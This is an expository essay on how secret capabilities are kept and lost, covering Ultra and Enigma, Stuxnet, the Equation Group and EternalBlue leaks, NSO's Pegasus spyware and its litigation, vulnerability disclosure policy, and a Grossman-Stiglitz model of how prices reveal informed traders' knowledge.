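O'Hara and Cernuschi (2013), in *The Other Ultra*, question the widely held view that Ultra gave Britain a decisive advantage in this campaign. In a passage quoted in the blog post *New article on ULTRA in the Med* (2013), they say that Ultra was not always accurate or timely in the two months before the battle, and that Hinsley credits it with sinkings unrelated to signals intelligence or to ships bound for Africa. Unknown to the British, Italian codebreakers often offset what Britain did know by reading low-grade signals from British aircraft,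 often in less than an hour.

The Italian success may have caused the British cover story to backfire. R. H. Humphreys, a senior official at Bletchley Park, wrote in a 1945 report that the Allies attacked Mediterranean ships revealed by Ultra only when they had a second source, such as air reconnaissance. If a reconnaissance plane reported a convoy by radio, the Italians might read the signal and learn that an attack was coming.

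O'Hara and Cernuschi's evidence covers two months of one campaign and doesn't affect Oehlen's figures for the Atlantic, but it shows how easily a historian can overstate a secret source's value by crediting it with every success that followed. Oehlen's comparison group reduces this problem, because the boats whose positions stayed secret show what would probably have happened without the codebreaking.

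### What secrecy cost the Allies

Secrecy also kept information from Allied officials and officers who needed it. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States was reading high-level Japanese diplomatic messages in an operation known as Magic. USCIB quotes the congressional investigation, which found that officials had apparently treated breaking the codes as more important than what the messages said. Many policymakers in Washington therefore knew nothing of the most relevant intelligence about Japan. The investigators thought careful paraphrasing could have protected the source. Wider circulation would have given more people a chance to recognise the danger, though it might not have prevented the attack.

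Brigadier Tiltman, a British liaison officer, told USCIB that at the start of the war Britain passed off all its high-grade decrypts as reports from secret agents. Officials who knew the true source used the reports properly. Some others guessed it and occasionally misused the information, which put the secret at risk. The rest discarded the reports as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". Britain had dropped this disguise by the end of 1943, though apparently for political reasons.

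The Americans could not tell a French army serving under their command in Europe about Ultra, so they passed on its conclusions without the evidence. The American estimates put the opposing German forces at a quarter of French strength, but the French believed the Germans were four times as strong as they were. The French protested for about six months before they began to trust the American figures.

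Humphreys thought commanders in the Mediterranean had been too timid with Ultra at first, but he defended their caution because they had too little experience to know how much they could safely do.

### Why Germany cleared Enigma

In 1939, according to Meyer in *Der Fall WICHER*, the Germans found decrypted messages and other evidence that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma. They could not learn from documents or interrogations how the Poles had done it, so they changed some procedures and dropped the matter. In October 1941, when Britain had been reading U-boat messages for months, the German navy reviewed its ciphers and found no problems, according to Mulligan (1985) in *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941*.

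In August 1943 the U-boat command recorded a warning from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma. Meyer says this report and other evidence caused a crisis over cipher security, but Times Higher Education says little action followed.

German experts accepted that someone could, in principle, break Enigma. In his contribution to Beesly and colleagues, the German historian Jürgen Rohwer writes that the naval machine had about 160 trillion possible combinations. The experts assumed that searching them would take too long to produce useful intelligence, because they did not foresee the machines the Allies built to do it.

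Germany was decrypting some Allied messages, which gave only approximate U-boat positions, so German analysts concluded that the Allies were relying on direction finding. The US Navy was disguising its decrypts as direction-finding estimates, so the analysts' conclusion is the closest thing to direct evidence that the disguise worked.

The cipher change of February 1942 also misled the Germans. Their results did not change immediately, and they took this as a sign that Enigma was secure. But U-boats spent much of that year off the American coast, where their success depended less on whether the Allies could reroute convoys. When the U-boats returned to the main convoy routes in the autumn, Allied losses rose sharply. The shift to American waters had probably hidden the effect of the new cipher.

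German confidence in Enigma helped Allied deception succeed, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Oehlen suggests that dictatorship played a part, because subordinates had reason to tell their leaders what they wanted to hear. He finds that more successful commanders became less likely to report their positions as they gained experience, with the daily chance falling from about 4% to 3% after 300 days on patrol, while other commanders did not change. The best captains may have suspected something that headquarters would not accept, though the evidence is only suggestive.

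Democracies made the same mistake. Beesly pointed out that German codebreakers were reading many Allied convoy orders until the Allies changed their code in June 1943, and that neither side knew the other was reading its messages. But the Allies set up specialist teams to attack their own ciphers, so they could find weaknesses without waiting for suspicious losses.

Dönitz never entirely trusted his experts. Late in the war he introduced special ciphers for individual U-boats, which the Allies could not break quickly enough to use. After the war he felt fairly reassured because the Allies reported no codebreaking. Britain confirmed the codebreaking only in 1974. When Dönitz learned of it, he said, "I have been afraid of this time and again".

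## Stuxnet and the Equation Group's hacking tools

Ships and aircraft that acted on decrypted Enigma messages carried no trace of the codebreaking. Hacking tools are harder to keep secret because the attacker usually has to put a copy on the target's computers, where the target or a security company may find and analyze it.

Stuxnet, the best-known example, was a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), which relies on unnamed participants, reports that the United States and Israel developed it in an operation code-named Olympic Games.

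### How Stuxnet hid the damage

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, which are tubes that spin at very high speed and are connected in groups of 164 called cascades. The centrifuges often broke even without sabotage. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, as saying that up to 10% failed each year. These breakdowns gave the attackers the same kind of cover that uncertainty about merchant shipping gave the Allies. One planner told The New York Times that they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

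*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) shows that Stuxnet contained two separate attacks. The first closed valves so that gas could not leave the centrifuges, and the rising pressure wore out their rotors. Before closing the valves, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop to the operators and alarm systems. It also monitored the centrifuges, apparently so that it could stop before destroying hundreds at once, because Iranian engineers could have traced the cause of such a disaster fairly easily. Langner estimates that hiding the attack took up more than half of the development cost, in a passage quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013).

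The second attack, introduced in 2009, changed the rotors' speed about once a month. It raised the speed by a third for 15 minutes. A month later it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Any display of rotor speed would have shown the old, normal value, because the worm had suspended the code that updated it. But Langner considers this attack much less stealthy than the first, because staff without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again.

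### How it spread and who found it

The oldest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected project files for the plant's Siemens control software, according to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*. Later versions used several zero-days and copied themselves across local networks and on USB sticks. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost direct access to people who could carry the worm into the plant. The new methods helped the worm spread further but also made it look suspicious to anyone who examined it.

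Political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that this kind of trade-off limits all cyber operations. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) explains his view that attackers who want more speed, intensity or control have to give up some of the other two, and that all three conflict with secrecy. Jason Healey replies that states have so far avoided riskier operations, so past cases may understate what such operations can achieve.

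On June 17, 2010, VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm. By late September the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Each copy of Stuxnet contained a log of the computers it had passed through, which probably helped the attackers learn about the plant's contractors and their other clients. Symantec also used the logs from 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. A version released in March 2010 caused 69% of those infections.

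Officials told The New York Times that the worm escaped because of a programming error, when an engineer connected a laptop to the centrifuges' controllers and later to the internet. Langner says this is technically impossible, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the code that spread the worm. He says contractors carried the worm to their other clients. Symantec's logs fit his account better, since the infections they record begin at organisations the attackers had deliberately infected and continue through those organisations' partners. If Langner is right, the attackers could have foreseen that the worm would spread.

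Langner speculates that the attackers no longer minded discovery much, because a public demonstration would show what American cyber weapons could do. There is no direct evidence of this. But after the worm became public, President Obama heard that it was unclear how much the Iranians knew and ordered the attacks to continue.

### Damage and delay

The IAEA's reports are the best evidence of physical damage. Albright and colleagues infer from them that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, over a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. In the worst-affected part of the plant, the number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to six in November. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades there.

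Stuxnet is a plausible cause of the centrifuge failures because its code returns the motors to 1,064 hertz, almost exactly the normal frequency of Iran's centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor controls that the worm looked for, and a batch of badly made centrifuges might have failed at the same time.

The New York Times gives a similar number but a different date, reporting that Stuxnet disabled nearly 1,000 of 5,000 working centrifuges a few weeks after its discovery, in the summer of 2010. The inspectors' figures deserve more weight because they were recorded at the time and don't depend on officials who had reason to be proud of the operation.

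Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme vary more widely:

- Langner puts it at two years.
- The Obama administration's internal estimates were 18 months to two years, according to a part of the Times article reproduced by the Atlantic Council.
- Axelrod and Iliev suggest about six months, because Iran lost only a fifth of its working centrifuges and seems to have repaired the damage within two months.
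- Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence inconclusive and thinks the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran on balance.

Sceptics point out that Iran kept producing more enriched uranium. Its stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The sabotage could still have caused a delay, since the stockpile might have grown faster without it. Albright and colleagues found that for some months after February 2010 Iran had to feed more uranium into its centrifuges to get the same output, though they don't know why. Nobody can make a comparison like Oehlen's between U-boats, because there was only one plant. Another section of the plant ran fairly well throughout, but Stuxnet may have attacked that section too.

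A more destructive attack might not have delayed Iran's nuclear program much longer. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had 5,000 spares, so Langner estimates that destroying every running centrifuge would not have set the program back more than two years either. If so, the attackers lost little by keeping the damage small enough to hide.

### Was it high in stealth and low in persistence?

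Axelrod and Iliev classify Stuxnet as having good stealth and low persistence, which in their model means the attackers should have used it as soon as possible. They infer low persistence from its four zero-days, any of which a software maker might have fixed at any time.

The flaws lasted longer than this suggests. Symantec notes that a security magazine published details of one, in Windows's printing software, in April 2009, but Microsoft didn't fix it until September 2010. Unrelated malware was exploiting another by November 2008, 20 months before Microsoft fixed it. If each flaw had a persistence of 0.87 to 0.94, the range implied by RAND's data, all four would have a 57% to 78% chance of surviving a year. The worm also had several ways to spread, so it could have lost one and kept working.

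A better argument for low persistence is that the pressure attack depended on the exact layout of the cascades, and Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in them over time. Langner says these changes would have made the attack useless. The attackers could not have saved it for a crisis several years away, even if nobody had discovered the flaws.

How long Stuxnet went undetected depends on the version. Someone uploaded a copy of the first version to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was until Symantec identified it in 2013. Axelrod and Iliev say Stuxnet avoided detection for 17 months, but Symantec's earliest sample of the 2009 version is only a year older than VirusBlokAda's report. The March 2010 version, which spread most widely, went undetected for about three months.

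The attackers therefore had some control over their stealth, and they gave up much of it for reach. Their early use of Stuxnet doesn't confirm the classification, because in Axelrod and Iliev's model either high stealth or low persistence alone can justify acting at once.

### How reused code exposed other operations

Once researchers had studied Stuxnet, they could recognise related programs. In October 2011 a Hungarian laboratory sent Symantec a spying program called Duqu. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere describe it as nearly identical to Stuxnet and conclude that its creators either wrote Stuxnet or had access to its source code.

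At least five hacking groups had infected a single computer in the Middle East. While investigating one of these groups, researchers at the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky noticed a component that didn't belong to any of the five. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) traces it to a group that had been active since at least 2001. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* notes that many people believe the group is part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) or sponsored by it.

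The Equation Group used its best tools sparingly. It first infected a computer with a small program that checked whether the victim was interesting, and installed a full spying system only if so. Its most advanced tool rewrote a hard drive's built-in software, so the infection survived even if the owner wiped the disk. Kaspersky found only a few victims of this tool and thought the group was saving it for the most valuable ones. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a capability that is hard to replace should be saved in this way.

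The Equation Group reused code. Kaspersky found 20 versions of the same encryption routine, written in an unusual way, across the group's programs. The group's 2008 worm, Fanny, mapped networks with no internet connection. It exploited two zero-days that later appeared in Stuxnet, so Kaspersky concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers were the same or worked closely together.

Kaspersky's products first detected and blocked Fanny in December 2008, but no one recognised the zero-days inside it at the time. A defender can therefore stop an attack without exposing the capability behind it, although in this case the old records became evidence years later.

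Reusing a component across operations saves money, but exposing one operation can then expose the others. Suppose ten operations share a component and each has a 5% chance of exposing it in a given year. If these risks are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will expose it, and investigators can then look for the component in the others.

### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

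In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools and offered to auction more. Kaspersky soon found the Equation Group's unusual encryption code in the files. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

On April 14, 2017, the Shadow Brokers released a set of attacks on Windows, including EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over a computer across a network without its user doing anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that one former employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite". The agency told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the tool had been stolen, and Microsoft released a fix on March 14, a month before the leak.

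Many organisations had not installed the fix when WannaCry appeared on May 12. WannaCry locked the files on infected computers, demanded payment, and used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on June 27, entering through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It also demanded payment, but victims had no way to recover their files. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, and Western governments blamed the Russian military. EternalBlue accounts for only part of this damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to computers that had the fix.

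Stuxnet became known because its owners used it on more and more computers. EternalBlue stayed secret through years of use, then became public because somebody stole it.

In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a risk of theft lowers stealth and persistence by the same proportion, because a thief can take a tool whether or not its owner is using it. In their die game with a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, a one-in-four chance each year that a thief makes the capability useless lowers persistence to 0.6 and stealth to 0.3. The capability's value drops from 5.77 to 4.87, and the best threshold for using it drops from 3 to 2, so a holder who can't guard a secret well should use it sooner.

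The model leaves out the most serious consequence of a theft, which is that the holder loses the tool while other people gain it and may use it to attack the holder's own country and its allies. A theft can also expose many tools at once, whereas use tends to expose them one at a time.

A leak can expose tools that nobody caught in use. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage program from 2005 whose name appeared in a file that the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Symantec's *Fast16* reports that the program tampered with two engineering programs that can simulate explosions. Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that it waited until a simulated nuclear device was close to a chain reaction, then falsified the pressure inside the uranium core so that engineers would think it was too low. The target was probably Iran.

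Researchers took nine years to follow up the name Fast16 in the leak, and by then the program was obsolete. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its main component doesn't run on Windows 7 or later. Fast16 shows that a sabotage tool can stay secret after it stops being useful. It damaged calculations instead of machines, which left less to investigate.

### When the target keeps a copy

Targets can also copy the tools that attackers use on them. In 2019 Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, had used a version of an Equation Group tool called DoublePulsar in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one, and the group did not seem to have the rest of the Equation Group's software. Symantec therefore thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tool from network traffic recorded during an attack. Symantec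 could not rule out that Buckeye had broken into an Equation Group server or had help from an insider.

Check Point, an Israeli security company, found a closer match in 2021. It showed that an attack program used by APT31, another Chinese group, was a clone of an Equation Group program dating from at least 2013. The clone gave an intruder full control of a Windows computer, and researchers had assumed that APT31 wrote it. Check Point concluded that the group had obtained the original files by 2014. The clone remained in use until March 2017, when Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited after a report from the American defence company Lockheed Martin. The source of the report suggests that APT31 may have used the clone against an American target.

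The code shows that APT31 had the files, but not how it got them. APT31 might have captured them during an Equation Group attack on a Chinese network or on another network that APT31 was watching, or it might have stolen them from the Equation Group's servers.

The Equation Group also copied from others. Kaspersky reports that it captured an attack program from the hackers behind Aurora, a 2009 campaign that Google and others had traced to China, and reused it against government users in Afghanistan.

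A hacking tool may keep working for its first owner after a rival copies it, because the rival also wants the software flaw that the tool exploits to stay secret. The owner then has no sign that it has lost exclusive use of the tool. It may therefore overestimate the benefit of hiding the flaw from the software's maker, since the secrecy also protects the rival's attacks.

### Keeping or disclosing a flaw

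In the United States, a board of officials from intelligence, defence and civilian agencies decides whether to tell a software maker about a newly discovered flaw. The White House published the rules for this Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017, after WannaCry. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm they could do with it. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for spying, military operations or law enforcement, and considers whether the government could get the same results another way.

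Supporters of keeping some flaws secret argue that rivals will go on using theirs, and that two hackers seldom find the same one. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which researchers independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of hundreds of browser flaws over three years. The same research found more than 400 serious flaws in Firefox and 800 in Chrome in that time, so fixing one may not hinder an attacker much. A fix can also show criminals where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who is slow to install the fix.

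The case for disclosing a software flaw is strongest when almost everyone uses the software, because a government that keeps the flaw secret also leaves its own hospitals and companies exposed. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of EternalBlue to someone stealing the US military's Tomahawk missiles.

Rediscovery rates also understate the risk of keeping a flaw secret. At the 5.7% a year found in RAND's data, a flaw kept for five years, as EternalBlue was, has about a one-in-four chance of becoming public. The 5.7% rate predates AI systems that search for flaws, and it leaves out flaws that rivals find and keep secret, as well as copies they capture from attacks. The large supply of flaws can also be a reason to disclose them, since an agency that discloses one can look for another.

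Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but did not say how long it had used them first. The US government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept.

In 2018 Britain published a process similar to the American one. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so officials can learn of a flaw before a fix exists.

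Governments can also buy access to a flaw without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

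## The Pegasus spyware and its many customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sells governments access to phones without sharing the technical details. Its main product, Pegasus, is spyware that copies a phone's messages, passwords and location, records calls, and can switch on the microphone and camera. The reported price is $3 million to $30 million per government (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

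NSO could be open about selling spyware, and its brochure appeared on an Israeli defence ministry website. But it had to hide the software flaws that let Pegasus into a phone, and its customers wanted to hide whom they were spying on. A careless customer could expose both the flaws and the targets.

### Why NSO couldn't control its own exposure

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found what appears to be a 2013 Pegasus manual among emails leaked from a rival spyware company. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) explains how an attack works. The customer sends the target a link in a text message. If the target opens it, a relay server passes the request to a server at the customer's premises, which checks the type of phone and sends back an attack that suits it. If the attack fails, the phone opens a harmless website. In a "zero-click" attack, the target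 doesn't have to do anything.

According to the Pegasus manual, avoiding suspicion matters more than keeping the spyware running. Pegasus recorded sound through the microphone only when the phone was idle with its screen off, and it could delete itself if discovery seemed likely. A chain of relay servers hid which government was behind an attack.

But the customers decided how often to attack, and they had less reason than NSO to be careful. Suppose 50 customers share a method worth 1,000 to them in total, and each use has a 1% chance of exposing it. The group loses 10 on average with each use, but the customer who attacks loses only 0.2. Customers will therefore carry out many attacks that gain them less than the group loses, and each new customer makes this problem worse.

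Some customers also attacked people who were unusually likely to notice, such as activists who had been hacked before and often knew researchers who would examine their phones. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) argue in *FORCEDENTRY* that NSO's business model "contains the seeds of their ongoing unmasking", because selling spyware to governments that abuse it helps watchdogs find it.

### The text messages of 2016

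In August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received two text messages promising secrets about torture in the country's prisons. Attackers had already targeted him with two other companies' spyware, so he forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab instead of opening the links.

Citizen Lab recognised the web address. While tracking a hacking group probably linked to the UAE government, it had found a suspicious site and searched the internet for servers that behaved the same way. It found 237, some of which had once answered requests in the same unusual way as servers registered to NSO. The web addresses suggested targets in the UAE, Mexico and at least 13 other countries, so one customer's operation had led researchers to servers that other customers were using too.

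The researchers opened Mansoor's link on their own iPhone and captured the attack, which exploited three zero-day flaws. The spyware's files contained the word "Pegasus" hundreds of times. Apple fixed the flaws about ten days after Citizen Lab reported them.

NSO replaced the lost method with better ones. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* describes zero-click attacks from May 2018 onwards. Outsiders don't know whether NSO's customers lost access to iPhones in the meantime, because the company may have had other methods in reserve.

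### WhatsApp and the 1,400 phones

In May 2019 the messaging service WhatsApp discovered that NSO was using a flaw in its calling feature to install Pegasus. Marczak and colleagues report that the attacks reached more than 1,400 phones in the two weeks that WhatsApp observed them. If each attack had an independent chance of being discovered, that chance would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,000 for the method to have at least an even chance of going undiscovered through 1,400 attacks.

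The risks were linked because every attack passed through WhatsApp's servers. NSO had reverse-engineered the app and built a modified version that sent the spyware through those servers. WhatsApp could therefore detect the attacks even if no target noticed them, and once it had found one, it could look for the rest.

WhatsApp blocked the method that month and sued NSO in October. Court filings later showed that this method, Eden, was the second of three. CyberScoop reports that WhatsApp had disabled the first, Heaven, in 2018. After losing Eden, NSO developed a third, Erised, and used it until at least May 2020, seven months after WhatsApp sued. Changes to WhatsApp eventually disabled that one too. According to a filing quoted in Security Affairs' *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits even after Meta-owned company sued it*, NSO's witnesses refused to say whether the company had developed any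 others.

WhatsApp's lawyers said some of the company's changes had stopped a method that no one had detected. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such changes lower a method's persistence, so NSO needed replacements even when its customers were careful.

### The Pegasus Project and the iPhone attacks of 2021

In July 2021 an international group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of phone numbers. The journalists believed that NSO's customers had selected these numbers as possible targets, which NSO disputed. Amnesty International examined phones for the project and found traces of Pegasus, including evidence of a successful zero-click attack that month on an iPhone 12 with the latest software. It also published 700 web addresses connected with Pegasus. NSO had redesigned its server network since 2016, but its repeated mistakes had allowed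 Amnesty to keep track of it.

In 2020 NSO's customers were using KISMET, a zero-click method that worked through Apple's iMessage. Apple then tried to stop such attacks by adding BlastDoor, which isolates and checks incoming messages, but NSO got around it with a new method, FORCEDENTRY. SecurityWeek (2021) notes that the new method came to light only eight months after Apple added BlastDoor, and Citizen Lab believes customers were using it by February 2021. Security Affairs' *New zero-click exploit used to target Bahraini activists’ iPhones with NSO spyware* reports that attackers hacked nine Bahraini activists between June 2020 and February 2021, some of them with both methods.

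Citizen Lab found the FORCEDENTRY files in a backup of a Saudi activist's phone. It had examined the phone in March 2021 but noticed the files only when it re-examined the backup later. They looked like images and matched crashes it had seen on another hacked phone. Citizen Lab sent them to Apple on September 7, and Apple released a fix on September 13.

To hide its activity, Pegasus had deleted entries from the phone's record of data use, but it had left some behind. Citizen Lab had seen this error only with Pegasus. The spyware also ran under a name that Citizen Lab had found on an Al Jazeera journalist's phone in 2020 and had deliberately kept unpublished. If Citizen Lab had published the name, NSO could have changed it.

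### Discoveries from 2022 to 2026

NSO soon had new ways into iPhones. The Record's *NSO Group used iOS exploits to spy on human rights advocates* reports that customers used at least three zero-click methods in 2022, including against two people at a Mexican organisation for victims of military abuses. In September 2023 Citizen Lab checked the phone of someone working for a civil society group in Washington and found another zero-click method, which used malicious images attached to iMessages. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) announced the discovery about a week later, when Apple released a fix.

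That fix did not end the attacks either. According to TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor's Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash*, Amnesty found that Serbian journalists were targeted with Pegasus as recently as February 2025.

In June 2026 Meta, WhatsApp's owner, said it had disrupted new attacks linked to NSO. Meta had investigated user reports and found messages that tried to get people to click on malicious links, as the messages to Mansoor had. NSO may no longer have had a zero-click method that worked through WhatsApp, or its customers may have been saving one for more important targets. The links led to outside websites, so there was no flaw in WhatsApp's software to fix. Meta instead took down the accounts and groups it said NSO had created for testing.

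### Who chooses the targets

NSO says that its customers choose the targets and use Pegasus to investigate criminals and terrorists. Critics reply that NSO does more than supply the tool. *NSO – not government clients – operates its spyware* (Kirchgaessner, November 2024) reports sworn testimony from NSO employees that the company "installs and extracts" the information. Both accounts could be true, since a government could choose a phone number and leave the hacking to NSO's system, but then NSO couldn't claim to be only a supplier.

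NSO also chooses its customers and can cut them off. In its January 2026 transparency report, the company promised to respect human rights but, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, did not say how many customers it had rejected, suspended or dropped over abuses. Earlier reports had included such details.

NSO's limits on targeting did not always protect the people they were meant to. The company has long said that it designed Pegasus not to target American phone numbers, but *NSO Group Acquired*, a blog post quoting the news site TechCrunch, notes that NSO was caught in 2021 targeting about a dozen US government officials abroad.

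### Trade restrictions and the WhatsApp judgment

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts exports to companies the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. American firms now need a licence to send NSO American technology, and Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that officials refuse applications by default. The listing does not freeze NSO's assets or ban all dealings with it. The department based its decision on the people NSO's customers had targeted, including journalists, activists and embassy workers, rather than on the flaws Pegasus exploited.

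WhatsApp's lawsuit moved more slowly. NSO claimed the immunity that protects foreign governments, but in January 2023 the US Supreme Court let the case proceed. Israel was also trying to keep NSO's secrets out of court. Rueckert and Pfenniger (2024) report that in July 2020 the Israeli government requested the seizure of files at NSO's offices. The American judge, Phyllis Hamilton, later penalised NSO for failing to hand over the Pegasus source code. In December 2024 she found the company liable for breaking federal and California hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service.

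A jury then awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. In October 2025, *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, for a total of about $4.4 million. Hamilton reasoned that precedent limited punitive damages to nine times the compensation, because there had been too few smartphone surveillance cases for her to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious".

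The injunction could cost NSO much more. It bars the company from creating WhatsApp accounts, collecting data from the service or developing software that interacts with it, but does not cover other apps or NSO's foreign government customers. NSO told the court that the ban could force it out of business, though it had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during NSO's appeal, and in May 2026 eleven civil society groups filed a brief supporting the ban.

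In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over the new phishing messages. A Meta investigator said he had found 23 accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts, but WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had identified them. On October 16 Hamilton ruled that the evidence was too weak. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that WhatsApp feared disclosing the details would make spyware harder to catch. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Detection methods can also become less useful once they are used, and both companies chose to protect theirs rather than strengthen their cases in court.

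### What it cost to stay in business

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers discovered at least ten separate methods of getting Pegasus onto a phone. NSO probably had others that went undetected, because researchers mostly examined the phones of activists and journalists. Citizen Lab would be less likely to learn of an attack on a drug trafficker or a foreign minister.

NSO survived because it could keep finding new ways to install Pegasus. In August 2024 its chief executive testified that it still had ways to do so. The next month its head of research was asked whether NSO still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security, and replied, "this is our business". WhatsApp's lawyers compared the company to a safecracker "who still has all his tools".

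Being able to replace a lost method changes the timing problem in Axelrod and Iliev's model, because the holder then risks at most the price of a replacement plus the income missed while waiting for it. A seller with replacements ready can therefore let its customers use even very valuable methods heavily.

Nobody outside NSO knows what the replacements cost. In November 2015 the company Zerodium paid $1 million for a set of iPhone flaws similar to those used against Mansoor. At that price, one Pegasus contract would pay for three to 30 sets. The comparison leaves out the salaries of NSO's researchers and the cost of failed attempts, and prices may have changed since 2015.

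Finding new methods depends on people and suppliers, and the trade restrictions affect both. Arab News reports that the Entity List makes it much harder for American researchers to sell a listed company information or technology. Each of Apple's fixes removed one method, while the listing made it harder to develop the next. The injunction also makes it harder to develop new methods against WhatsApp, because it prohibits NSO from taking the app's code apart.

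NSO is still in business but appears to be worth much less. In 2015 its owner, the American investment firm Francisco Partners, was reportedly considering a sale at a valuation of up to $1 billion. Two of the founders bought the company back in 2019. In October 2025 American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds took control in a deal that Calcalist puts at several tens of millions of dollars. Nobody paid the $1 billion that the owner hoped for, so the fall in value is uncertain. The lawsuit and trade restrictions also make it hard to say how much of the fall came from losing methods.

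The new owners appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Globes' *NSO appoints ex-US Ambassador David Friedman as chair* reports that he and the investors want NSO removed from the Entity List, which would make it easier to sell to federal agencies and to buy American equipment and software. Tech Policy Press estimates that NSO spent at least $7.6 million lobbying against the restrictions between 2020 and 2024, more than the WhatsApp judgment against it. SpyLedger (2026), a database of surveillance companies, still showed NSO on the list in June 2026.

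## How prices reveal what an informed trader knows

NSO's customers could use a method for months before anyone noticed, but a trader reveals some information with every order, because buying tends to push a price up and selling tends to push it down. An informed trader knows something about an asset's value that other traders do not, perhaps because of an AI model that forecasts company profits better than anyone else's. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) describe the core issue as inference. Other traders see the buying and selling but not the information behind it, so they have to infer that information from the trades, and the informed trader has to allow for this.

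### Why prices can't reveal everything

If prices always reflected everything that any trader knew, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would have no research to reflect. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) modeled this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

In their model, the return on a risky asset has two parts. Traders can learn the first part by paying a cost, c, but nobody can learn the second. Traders who don't pay try to infer from the price what the others have learned. They can't do this exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may mean either good news or a small supply.

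As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more to everyone else and the advantage of paying shrinks, until informed and uninformed traders do equally well. If supply did not vary, the market could never settle. Whenever anyone paid, the price would reveal what they had learned, and each of them would do better to stop paying. But if nobody paid, the first trader to pay would profit, provided the information was cheap enough.

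When some traders pay and others don't, the price captures this share of the variation in the knowable part:

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

The variable a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of information, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by that of the unknowable part. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, the price captures 89% of what informed traders know. Halving c raises this to 95%.

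The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise hides informed traders better, but it also attracts more of them, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

An AI system that made research cheaper for everybody would therefore make prices more informative. The situation would be different if only one firm had such a system, because other traders could not use it to become informed. Grossman and Stiglitz also assume that each trader is too small to affect the price, whereas a firm trading heavily on its own forecasts has to consider how its orders affect the price it pays.

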